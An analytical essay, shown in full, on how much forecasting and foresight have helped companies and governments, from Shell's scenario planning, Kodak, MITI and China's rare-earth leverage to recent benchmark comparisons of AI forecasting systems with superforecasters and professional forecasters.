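Royal Dutch/Shell is the usual example of a company that gained by studying the outside world. Most of what people know about this work comes from Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario planners in the 1970s and described what they did in *Scenarios* (1985).

Since 1965 Shell had planned six years ahead on the assumption that oil demand would keep growing steadily. Studies that looked further ahead then suggested that buyers would soon be competing for oil instead of sellers competing for customers. In 1971 Wack's team wrote four scenarios with different assumptions about economic growth, taxes and demand for other fuels. The numbers were reasonable, but Shell's top managers did not know how to use the scenarios.

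The planners next asked what each oil-producing government would want. Oil companies expected Saudi Arabia to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but it could not usefully spend the income from that output and would do better to leave oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to shrink in the late 1970s, so it would prefer higher prices to higher output. No country had both plenty of oil and good reason to pump as much as importers needed. Wack called such facts "predetermined" and compared them to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which anyone can predict a flood downstream.

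In September 1972 Shell's team presented two groups of scenarios. In the first, oil supplies fell short in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate their agreement with the oil companies. The second group showed what would have to happen for business to continue as usual. One of these scenarios needed three "miracles". Explorers had to find huge amounts of oil in every region, governments had to sell all of it willingly, and no war or accident could interrupt supplies, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's explorers gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough. With three independent regions, the chance that all would is 0.3³, or under 3%.

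Managers liked the presentation, but Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on it in the following months. In 1973 the planners therefore dropped the comfortable scenarios and told managers that a disruption was certain, though they did not know when it would come or how much prices would rise. That October, during a war with Israel, Arab producers cut output and stopped selling to some countries. The oil price roughly quadrupled within months.

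The planners had been right about the danger, but their original date was about two years too late. Harvard Business Review (2013) says Shell's method "has never really been about predicting the future", yet the method is famous for this prediction. It was a real prediction, because the planners had rejected the alternatives in advance. strategy+business also credits Wack's group and its successors with warning of the 1979 oil shock, the price collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. Those claims are harder to judge, because a team that writes several scenarios every few years will often have one that resembles what happened.

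Wack reports three changes in Shell's behaviour: it gave its national companies more freedom to respond in their own way, prepared for a deeper recession than it would otherwise have expected, and warned its refiners that oil demand would grow more slowly than the economy. He does not quantify the benefit. The embargo came 13 months after the September presentation, and a new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service, so Shell had time to postpone or cancel projects but not to transform its business.

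Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* repeats a popular claim that Shell rose from seventh to second place among the big oil companies, and notes that scholars dispute the cause. Shell was already second in sales before the oil crisis, so the claim cannot be about size. It may be about profitability, but higher oil prices raised profits across the industry. Shell also made at least one bad purchase that looked sensible if oil was about to become scarce. In 1973 it bought half of an American nuclear reactor business, and lost heavily when electricity companies cancelled their orders.

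A later episode is closer to Barney's example. After war broke out between Iran and Iraq in 1980, Shell's competitors stockpiled oil. According to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell sold its surplus in 1981, before a glut appeared and prices collapsed. Shell therefore got a higher price than it would have after the collapse, though the introduction does not give the profit.

Shell probably gained something from its planners, which counts against Barney's view that studying the market gives nobody an edge. Other oil companies could also have compared Saudi reserves with Saudi spending. Wack's team even presented its conclusions to the governments of the main importing countries, but concluded that they would react only after the event. Shell had an advantage because it took the conclusions seriously about a year early, and it lost that advantage when the embargo convinced everyone else.

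### Kodak and digital photography

Kodak, the American company that dominated film photography, had far more warning than Shell and still went bankrupt in 2012. It built the first digital camera in 1975. For *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) searched the company's records and interviewed 27 people involved in its main decisions. They found that by 1978 Kodak was forecasting that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. Film sales peaked around 2000 and then collapsed, so the forecast was accurate more than twenty years ahead, which Barak and Edelman would not have expected of anyone.

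Kodak assessed digital photography again in 1981, around the time Sony introduced an electronic camera. Vince Barabba, its head of market intelligence, ran a large study of film and digital photography with the chief executive's support. According to *How Kodak Failed*, the study found that digital photography could replace film, but that Kodak had about ten years to prepare. The article attributes the company's later troubles to denial.

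Vinokurova and Kapoor found that Kodak was much more active than that explanation suggests. In the 1980s it accounted for 2% of all industrial research and development in the United States. It brought out dozens of digital products, set up separate digital divisions, bought a pharmaceutical company and hired two chief executives from outside. In the mid-1990s it invited other companies to buy it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* also rejects the claim that managers failed to see what was coming. Former managers have reason to defend their decisions, but Kodak's annual reports from the time describe many of the same products.

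Vinokurova and Kapoor offer several explanations for the failure. Until the late 1990s, Kodak's leaders judged digital projects by whether they could be as profitable as film, and none could. Nobody knew which digital products customers would want or how a company would make money from them. Film also kept growing for a long time. Digital cameras went on sale in the mid-1980s, but consumers did not buy many until the late 1990s, so for more than a decade film looked healthy and digital looked like a waste of money. Kodak also kept changing its leaders and strategies, and its employees lost confidence in where it was going.

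The profitability problem was severe because film customers paid again for every roll. Suppose a family earns Kodak 30 dollars a year in profit on film and prints, then switches to buying a 300-dollar digital camera every five years, on which Kodak makes 5%. Kodak's profit from the family over five years falls from 150 dollars to 15, even though it has kept the customer. Kodak did keep many of its customers, and in the mid-2000s it led the American market for digital cameras.

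Kodak's managers therefore needed causal forecasts of what each possible investment would earn, in addition to the 1978 forecast of what would happen to film. Kodak's Japanese rival Fujifilm faced the same decline and survived, largely by using its knowledge of film chemistry to make materials for flat screens, medical products and cosmetics. Barney expected companies to find this kind of opportunity by studying their own skills. Kodak had separated from its chemicals business in the 1990s to concentrate on images.

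The forecast might have been most useful if Kodak had run its film business for cash, spent less on replacing it and paid the money to shareholders. Few managers would choose that plan, and it would not have saved the company, but its owners might have ended up richer.

### Forecast errors at Japanese firms

Writers remember Shell and Kodak because their stories are dramatic, so neither case shows what an ordinary company gains from better forecasts. *Firm Performance and Macro Forecast Accuracy* (Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using a Japanese government survey. Each winter from 1989 to 2015, the government asked every company listed in Tokyo or Nagoya how fast it expected the national economy to grow in the year starting in April. About 40% replied. The main analysis covers 15,618 forecasts by 2,081 firms.

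All the companies were trying to predict the same number, so none had an easier task than the others. They also seem to have acted on their forecasts. When a firm's growth forecast was one percentage point higher, its workforce grew about 0.2 points more the next year and its investment about 2.4 points more.

Tanaka and colleagues then compared each firm's results across years, adjusting for changes common to all firms each year. When a firm's forecast was wrong by one additional percentage point, its profit was about 8% lower and its productivity about half a percent lower. Profit was about 10% lower when firms were too optimistic and about 6% lower when they were too pessimistic. In the working paper, pessimism had no clear effect on productivity, but according to the abstract of the published version (2020), errors in both directions predict lower productivity.

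Well-run firms might both forecast better and earn more, without the forecasts causing the profit. Comparing each firm with itself over time removes lasting differences in management, but management can also change. Tanaka and colleagues therefore added each firm's average error over the previous five years, which should reflect the quality of its managers better than a single forecast. The latest error still predicted lower profit, and the five-year average had no detectable effect. Errors about the following year also had no detectable relation to current profit, which makes it less likely that low profits caused bad forecasts. The link between errors and profit was strongest in firms that did not export and whose share prices reacted most to news about the Japanese economy, as one would expect if the forecasts mattered.

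These are good checks, but 8% still seems too large to be the effect of one wrong number. In the researchers' basic model, a company hires and invests for the demand it expects. Let *r* be expected demand divided by actual demand. With a commonly assumed value for how readily customers switch between products (an elasticity of 5), the model gives:

profit as a share of the best possible = 5r⁴ − 4r⁵

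A firm that overestimates demand by 1% loses only 0.1% of its profit, because it hires slightly too many people and sells the extra output at a slightly lower price. An overestimate of 5% costs about 3% of profit, and one of 10% costs 12%. To lose 8%, the firm would have to misjudge its market by about 8%, and few firms' sales would change that much with one point of national growth. Fixed costs make the percentage loss larger, but even if they used up four fifths of the profit, a 1% overestimate would cost only 0.5%.

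A firm's error about the national economy probably also reflects other mistakes it made that year, such as misreading its customers. The 8% is the average loss in yen divided by the average profit in yen, so a few very large companies could account for much of it. The figure is better read as an upper estimate of what a more accurate growth forecast is worth.

A British study, *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2025), found that better-managed firms tended to forecast more accurately. It surveyed more than 20,000 firms in 2017 and 2020 and scored them on practices such as setting targets and monitoring performance. Firms at the 90th percentile of management scores made smaller errors than firms at the 10th. The difference was about 5% of the average error for forecasts of national growth and about 20% for forecasts of their own sales. This fits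 Barney's argument, since well-managed firms had a much larger advantage in predicting their own business than in predicting the economy.

Bloom and colleagues also found that firms with larger errors about their own sales were less likely to survive and had lower profit growth. But a company that unexpectedly loses its biggest customer will miss its sales forecast and lose money, even if nobody could have predicted the loss. Errors about national growth do not have this problem, and in the British data they had no detectable relation to profit growth. The researchers say they cannot separate cause from effect. Trials that give advice to randomly chosen firms can, and some have done so with AI advice to small businesses.

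### Firms rated on foresight

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, report much larger benefits over a longer period. In 2008 they asked managers at large European companies how complicated and changeable their markets were, and about their foresight practices, such as watching for new technologies, writing scenarios and testing new products. They used the answers to rate how much foresight each company needed and how much it had, and called a company "vigilant" if the two matched. Of the 83 companies with usable answers, 36% were vigilant.

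They then looked up the companies' results for 2015 and found profits for 70 of them and stock market values for 42.

| | Vigilant companies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Profitability, 2015 | 16% | 12% |
| Growth in market value, 2008–2015 | 75% | 25% |

About 63% of the companies that greatly outperformed their industries in 2015 had been vigilant in 2008, meaning that their foresight matched their needs, compared with 24% of those that did badly. The few companies with more foresight than they needed did worst on the stock market, losing 6% of their value on average. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that such companies may fail to carry out their plans.

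These differences are large, but the groups are small. The top and bottom fifths of 70 companies contain about 14 each, so swapping three companies between them would have erased the gap between 63% and 24%. If 36% of the 42 listed companies were vigilant, that group had about 15 members, and a single company whose value rose tenfold would account for 60 of its 75 percentage points of growth. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any difference above 15% as significant and did not calculate how often chance would produce their results.

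Rohrbeck and Kum usefully checked whether vigilant companies were just well run. If so, these companies should already have been ahead in 2008, but the most profitable companies that year were less prepared than the least profitable ones. However, profits tend to move back toward the average after an unusually good or bad year, whatever planning a company does. That could explain part of the vigilant companies' rise, especially since 2008 was the year of the financial crisis, but it does not explain why they finished above average.

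Other weaknesses make the size of the effect uncertain. Managers rated their own companies, and those who expected to do well may have given more confident answers. The 13 companies with no profit data may include some that failed or were taken over. Rohrbeck had designed the rating system, and Kum worked for a consultancy that advised companies on strategy. The study is reasonable evidence that planning for the future does not usually hurt, but the Japanese data are a much better guide to the value of accuracy.

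### How long the advantage lasts

Suppose a company's forecasts of national growth are wrong by 1.5 percentage points on average, and a better adviser reduces the error to 1 point. If the entire Japanese effect were causal, the company's profit would rise by about 4%. That gain would be welcome, but it would rarely be enough to drive a competitor out of business. The company would also have to forecast more accurately again the next year to keep the gain, because accuracy in earlier years had no detectable effect on profit.

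There may be little room for such an improvement. Tanaka and colleagues found that professional forecasters' average errors were not significantly smaller than the firms', although the professionals made fewer very large mistakes. Professionals can also be badly wrong together. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that the economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. A company could have gained a great deal by foreseeing the recession and cutting its inventories early, but hiring the best forecasters would have led it to make the same mistake as everyone else.

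A company can turn a short lead into a longer advantage by using it to start something that takes years to build. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) points out that companies must accumulate some of what they need, such as a reputation or experience in research, because they cannot buy it. A rival that starts five years late may not be able to catch up in one year by spending five times as much. How long the advantage lasts depends on how easily rivals can copy what the company has built or find a substitute for it. Kodak had decades of experience in digital imaging by the time its forecast came true, but other electronics companies could also make good digital cameras, and phone makers soon included cameras in their phones.

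## Industrial planners in Japan and China

Governments can try to do for a whole economy what Shell's planners did for one company, by working out early which industries will matter. They can then tax imports, lend at low interest rates and wait longer for a return than most companies can. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) became the most famous example after the Second World War. In the 1980s, many Americans thought its foresight was about to make Japan the world's leading economy.

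### How Japan chose its industries

MITI's planners favoured products that people spend more on as they get richer, such as cars, and industries in which new technology could raise productivity quickly. These choices required forecasts, but the forecasts were fairly easy because Japan was catching up, and its officials could see what Americans already bought and how American factories worked.

Until the early 1960s, MITI's most powerful tool was its control over foreign currency. Kiyota and Okazaki (2016), in *Assessing the Effects of Japanese Industrial Policy Change during the 1960s*, describe how the government drew up a currency budget every six months. A company that wanted to import certain goods had to ask MITI for the dollars to pay for them. Officials could keep out foreign competitors by allowing little currency for a product, as they did for cars in the early 1950s, when Japan's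 own car industry was still young. They could also give a favoured industry priority in buying foreign machinery. The government also offered cheap loans, subsidies and tax relief.

The same powers let officials make mistakes. In 1953 they delayed the foreign currency that the company now called Sony needed for a licence to make transistors. In the early 1960s they wanted to limit the number of car makers, which could have kept Honda out of the car industry, but parliament never passed the law. These cases suggest that companies sometimes forecast better than the planners, though two anecdotes don't show that the planners were usually wrong.

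Japan dismantled the currency system between 1960 and 1964, under pressure from the International Monetary Fund and its trading partners. Kiyota and Okazaki used the change to test how protection had affected 227 industries. When an industry lost its import quota, its output and employment fell, though tariffs reduced the decline. But neither tariffs nor the end of quotas had a detectable effect on productivity growth. Protection seems to have made these industries larger without making them more efficient, at least in the 1960s. It may have helped more in the 1950s, when many of them were new.

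### Two bets on computers

In the 1970s a senior member of NTT, Japan's telephone company, visited IBM and saw what he took to be a one-megabit memory chip for IBM's next series of computers, the "Future System". The news spread quickly in Japan, and MITI organised a joint project to develop denser chips, which ran from 1976 to 1980. Researchers from five rival companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, worked in a shared laboratory. According to SHMJ's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*, the project cost about 70 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion.

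METI, as the ministry is now called, reports that Japan's share of the world semiconductor market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. It also puts sales of products based on the research at more than 2.2 trillion yen over five years. That is about thirty times the project's cost, but the figure is for sales, not profits, and the five companies would have made memory chips anyway.

IBM had cancelled the Future System in 1975, so the project began with a false forecast of what IBM would do next. This did little harm because the more general forecast, that chips would keep getting denser, was right. Engineers had watched that trend for more than a decade. All five companies needed better ways to make denser chips, whatever products they later sold.

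MITI's next big computer project, the Fifth Generation project, began in 1982 and required a much harder forecast. It aimed to develop a new computer technology for handling knowledge, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Its designers chose logic programming, in which software draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, and planned machines with many processors working at once. Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) calls the project a commercial failure that contributed significantly to one branch of programming theory. Ordinary computers improved so fast that there was little reason to buy special ones, and AI later advanced mainly through systems that learn from data. The planners were right that AI would matter, but they were decades early and chose the wrong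 method.

Both projects alarmed Japan's competitors. In 1983 the United States and Britain started large computing programmes, partly to meet a Fifth Generation threat that never materialised. SHMJ's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* describes how the chip project led to a dispute over what Americans called "targeting". In 1986 Japan agreed to stop selling chips below cost and to let foreign makers take a larger share of its market. Chip prices rose, which helped Samsung of South Korea become the largest producer of memory chips in the early 1990s. By 2019 Japan's share of the world chip market had fallen to about 10%.

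### Did the favoured industries do better?

*Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (Beason and Weinstein, 1993) tested the planners' record across 13 broad industries. It compared the subsidised loans, subsidies, tariffs and tax relief each industry got with the average across industries. This comparison matters because a cheap loan draws workers and capital into an industry only if other industries can't get the same loan, as *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade* (Pinkovskiy, 2008) explains.

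Beason and Weinstein found that a disproportionate share of Japanese government help went to slow-growing industries. Workers and capital did move towards the favoured industries, but they found no evidence that the help raised productivity. In The Hill's *Japanese industrial policy is not a good model for America*, Beason mentions one exception, a small gain from government loans to mining, a declining industry. Pinkovskiy repeated the test for 1992 to 1998 and again found no reliable link between help and growth. *Industrial Policy, Innovation Policy, and Japanese Competitiveness*, a survey of such research, concludes that most of the money went to large, politically influential "backward" sectors. If so, the planners' forecasts may have been good, but politicians did not follow them when spending much of the money.

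Some writers judge the planners' record more favorably. Chalmers Johnson's 1982 book *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* credited the ministry with running an effective "developmental state", though the Mercatus Center's *‘Japan Inc.’ and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse* is critical of the book. Atkinson (2022), in *Japan’s Industrial Policies Do Work, But Urgent Reforms Are Needed*, argues that an index of advanced industries gives a better picture of Japan than its overall growth does. But measuring an industry's strength doesn't establish how much of it came from government help.

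Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2023) raise a more serious objection in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*. They argue that correlations like Beason and Weinstein's can't show whether government help worked. Suppose electronics grows by 10% a year without help, while shipbuilding would grow by only 2% because shipyards and steelmakers are each waiting for the other to invest. Government help more than doubles shipbuilding's growth, to 5%, but a researcher sees only that the favoured industry grew half as fast as the other. The figures would look the same if shipbuilding had got the money through political connections and would have grown by 5% without it.

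Beason and Weinstein looked at productivity one and five years after the help, but that doesn't solve the problem if officials kept helping the same troubled industries. Kiyota and Okazaki add that 13 industries are too few, because MITI chose much narrower groups of products. The test is therefore good evidence against the belief that Japan consistently backed its fastest-growing industries, but weaker evidence about particular projects, such as the one on memory chips.

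Juhász and colleagues also think governments can succeed without being especially good at picking winners, as long as they stop supporting losers. In Chile, four successful projects of a public-private foundation, including salmon farming, reportedly paid for all its other ventures. A government that can drop its failures quickly needs less foresight, though the failing companies will usually lobby to keep their support.

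### The forecast that Japan would overtake America

By the late 1980s, many commentators expected Japan to have the world's largest economy within a generation. Measured in dollars, Japanese output had risen from about a third of American output in 1985 to nearly three fifths in 1988. Extending that trend would have put Japan ahead by the early 1990s.

Almost all of this rise came from the exchange rate, since the yen nearly doubled in value against the dollar in those three years. Japan also had only half as many people as the United States, so to match the American economy, each person would have had to produce twice as much as an American. A country can get close to the leader's productivity by copying its technology, but it can't easily reach double that level this way. *Why Did Japan Stop Growing?* argues that this source of growth had begun to run out in the 1970s, as Japan caught up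 with more advanced economies.

Economic policy then made the slowdown worse. The central bank halved its main interest rate from 5% to 2.5% between January 1986 and February 1987 to offset the strong yen, according to Econlib. Share and land prices soared. The bank raised the rate to 6% by 1990, and by August 1992 share prices had fallen more than 60% from their peak. In 2024 Japan's output was about 14% of America's, partly because the yen had weakened again.

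Few people could have predicted the timing of the crash, but the limits of catch-up growth and the size of the population were known. The forecasters had simply extended a recent trend, as Allen Dulles did with Soviet industry in 1959.

### How China came to dominate rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets, electronics and weapons. Most are fairly common, but separating them takes many rounds of chemical treatment and leaves toxic, often radioactive waste. The Mountain Pass mine in California was the leading source until the 1980s.

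China had a natural advantage in rare earths because a huge iron mine in Inner Mongolia yields them as a by-product. In the 1970s the chemist Xu Guangxian found more efficient ways to separate them. The government began refunding taxes on rare-earth exports in 1985, and in 1990 it barred foreign companies from mining the metals. In 1992 Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, reportedly compared rare earths to the oil of the Middle East.

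Western companies meanwhile left the business. In 1995 General Motors sold its magnet subsidiary, Magnequench, to investors including two state-linked Chinese companies, and production later moved to China. This fits Barney's argument that buyers get bargains by seeing value that sellers miss. Mountain Pass leaked radioactive waste water, could not match Chinese prices and stopped mining in 2002. By 2010 China produced about 97% of the world's rare earths.

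Low costs and weak environmental rules probably did more than any long-term plan to drive foreign mines out of business, although Deng's remark is often taken as proof of such a plan. For years, hundreds of small Chinese mines, many of them illegal, competed with one another and dumped their waste cheaply. Officials in Beijing complained that the country was selling a strategic resource for too little. Foresight seems to have mattered more in how China used its position. The government encouraged companies to refine the metals and make magnets at home instead of exporting ore, and later merged most of the industry into a few state-controlled groups.

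### What the export controls achieved

China seems to have first used this position against a rival in September 2010. Japan had arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near islands that both countries claim. Traders then reported that rare-earth shipments to Japan had stopped, and within days Japan released the captain. The Chinese government denied an embargo, and economists who later checked the trade data found little sign of a complete one. China had also detained four Japanese citizens, so pressure over rare earths may not have been the deciding factor in the captain's release.

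China had also cut its worldwide export quotas that summer, and prices rose roughly tenfold by mid-2011. Japan responded by financing Lynas, an Australian producer, and by finding ways to use less of the metals. Japan reduced China's share of its supply from about 90% to 60%, but this took roughly a decade. An American company reopened the Mountain Pass mine and went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. China ended its quotas the same year, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

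The second use was much more effective. In April 2025, China responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including two that strong magnets need to withstand heat. Its magnet exports fell by about three quarters within two months, and Ford had to stop production at a Chicago factory for a week. In June the United States agreed to lift restrictions on selling China chip-design software and jet engines in return for faster licences. Washington had imposed those restrictions only weeks earlier, partly because China was issuing licences so slowly, so the deal mostly restored access that China had just lost.

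In October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign products containing Chinese material. After the Chinese and American presidents met that month, China suspended these new controls for a year. The United States halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods and suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Suspending the rule was a larger concession than the tariff cut, because the rule was a new means of pressure that Washington had wanted to use. But China also promised to buy American soybeans, and American businesses had their own reasons to want lower tariffs, so the rare earth controls can't explain the entire agreement.

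China has kept most of this leverage. It still refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, and its April 2025 licensing requirements remain in force (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). On 9 November 2026, China extended the suspension of its October controls by only two months, ahead of an expected meeting between the presidents (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). It has also suspended until 27 January its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but sales to military users remain forbidden (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

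Western governments had fifteen years of warning after 2010 and could have acted on it cheaply. The United States imported only about 170 million dollars' worth of rare-earth metals and compounds in 2024, so stockpiling several years' supply would have cost less than a fighter squadron. However, many factories need finished magnets, which are harder to stockpile because they come in many shapes. The forecast was accurate and widely believed, but private companies had little reason to pay for a mine that would lose money whenever China cut its prices. The American government took on part of that risk only in July 2025, when it bought a stake in the owner of Mountain Pass and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. The company's large new magnet factory is due to open in 2028.

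### Where Made in China 2025 fell short

China's government made a much more explicit forecast in 2015. Its ten-year plan, Made in China 2025, named ten industries that would matter, including computer chips, aircraft, robots, electric cars and medical equipment. One goal was for China to supply 70% of its own core components and basic materials by 2025.

Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, finds large successes in electric cars, telecommunications and power equipment. MERICS, a German research institute on China, also sees upgrading in many of the plan's ten industries. Rhodium Group found that Chinese companies advanced most where capital was plentiful, the home market was large, or the industry was new and had no established foreign leader, all of which were true of electric cars.

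China's plans clearly fell short in aircraft. Rhodium Group counted China as dependent on imports for a type of product if it imported at least twice as much as it exported. By that measure, China was dependent for 41% of aerospace product types in 2015 and 40% in 2023. China now has its own narrow-body airliner, the C919, but the engine comes from a French-American company and needs an American export licence. Washington withheld those engines, among other goods, during the 2025 dispute over rare earths.

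China's planners correctly saw the danger of relying on foreign chip technology, but they could not remove it. China's imports of chip-making equipment more than tripled after 2015. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has never been allowed to sell them to China. ASML and its partners took about two decades to develop these machines, which depend on specialised mirrors and lasers from other companies. A Chinese team reportedly had a prototype by 2025, but it had not yet produced working chips.

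Studies of individual companies are less favourable than Rhodium Group's survey of industries. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, examined 1,657 manufacturers listed on Chinese stock exchanges from 2011 to 2018. The government never published a list of the companies it supported, so they treated the 718 companies that mentioned the plan by name in their annual reports as participants. They compared how participants and other companies changed over time.

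After joining, participants received about 20% more in innovation subsidies than they otherwise would have. Their research spending rose by about 0.45 percentage points, from an average of around 4% of sales. But Branstetter and Li found no clear gain in patents, productivity or profits. The margins of error allow for a rise of at most about 1% in output per worker, or about 5% in total factor productivity. Extending the data to 2021 did not change the main results.

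These results don't show that Chinese industrial policy as a whole failed. SCCEI's *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More* notes that the other companies received just as much in total subsidies, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of relabelling some of the money. Much of the government's support also came through tax relief and cheap credit from state banks, and many of the most successful new companies were not listed on Chinese stock exchanges. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that planners knew which companies would make the best use of extra money. Rhodium Group also reports heavy waste from local governments all backing the same industries, and stagnant productivity growth across the economy.

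The plan's published targets for market share also alarmed foreign governments. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on $50 billion worth of Chinese goods, choosing many of them from the plan's industries. It also tightened controls on technology exports. Chinese officials soon stopped mentioning the plan.

### How long a rival needs to catch up

China's leaders recognised the importance of both rare earths and advanced chips, so the quality of their forecasts does little to explain why China succeeded more in rare earths. It had invested in that industry for decades, and its rivals were glad to leave a dirty, unprofitable business. In chips, China had to catch up with companies that had invested for just as long and whose governments were determined to protect their lead.

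An early forecast therefore gives a country leverage over its rivals only if the country builds something they need and can't quickly replace. As a rough estimate, if a new mine, refinery and magnet factory take eight years to build and a stockpile lasts one, the country that controls the supply has about seven years in which a threat to stop exports is serious. It loses some of that time whenever it uses the threat, because its rivals start building. Japan started building after 2010 and was better prepared in 2025 than the United States, which mostly waited until its factories ran short.

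## AI forecasters and AI advisers in trials

A rival may need only months to match a good AI forecaster, compared with years to open a mine and a refinery. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialist companies' forecasting systems. The best of those systems now predict political and economic events about as well as superforecasters. Trials of AI advisers, which help people choose what to do, have had much more mixed results.

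### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are language models run by a program that takes them through a research routine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes a leading system from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into smaller questions, searches for recent information on each, and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

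If the question is whether a government will fall by March, for example, the smaller questions might be how many seats its coalition holds, when the next budget vote is, and how often similar governments have fallen within a few months.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs its own bots on a prompt of less than a page. It tells the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to happen. It also tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

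Metaculus combines forecasts on yes-or-no questions by taking the median. If five forecasts are 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 80%, the median is 30% and the average is 38%. The median is safer if the 80% came from a model that misread a date.

AI forecasters are cheap and fast. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost 8 dollars, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A team of human superforecasters would have needed weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. A system from a competitor, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and one human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, though all three forecasts may be wrong.

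Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of work it can do (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In 2025 he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian election board documents. He says a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

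### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with people at forecasting. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half ask about data series such as share prices. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still beat the best model by about 0.02 on the Brier score. A straight-line projection at the time had the best model matching superforecasters in November 2026.

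The institute announced likely parity in July, four months ahead of that projection. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the scores on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so its scores can be roughly converted into Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Index | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|
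| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

"Likely parity" means that the institute could not detect a difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so the evidence for parity is weaker there.

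The human scores date from 21 July 2024, when thirty-nine superforecasters answered the questions once. The AI systems have answered different questions since. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, because working in teams improved accuracy considerably in the tournament that made superforecasters famous.

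The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in October that it was gathering more human forecasts. Good Judgment fears that repeating the old design would only make the comparison more recent, not better. A new round would be more useful if the superforecasters could discuss the questions and revise their forecasts, as they do for paying clients.

Another objection, which may matter more for rivalries, is that forecasters could see the market's price on market questions, and that price is itself a forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who simply submitted the price would score 70.9 on the index for market questions. Basic models that the institute ran itself scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it.

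Dominus tested 527 entries and found 442 significantly less accurate than the market price. After an adjustment for the number of tests, none was demonstrably more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On 57 market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. They had also seen the price.

Market prices are public, so an AI forecaster gives a government an advantage only if it improves on them. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted the US central bank's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The system did no better or worse than the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. However, the test period included little more than a dozen decisions,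 and most were easy to predict by the day before.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids comparing bots with old human scores by giving professional forecasters and bots the same questions in the same season. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on other questions, combines their forecasts, and compares the result with the combined forecast of ten professionals.

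| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Zero means equal accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, the score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

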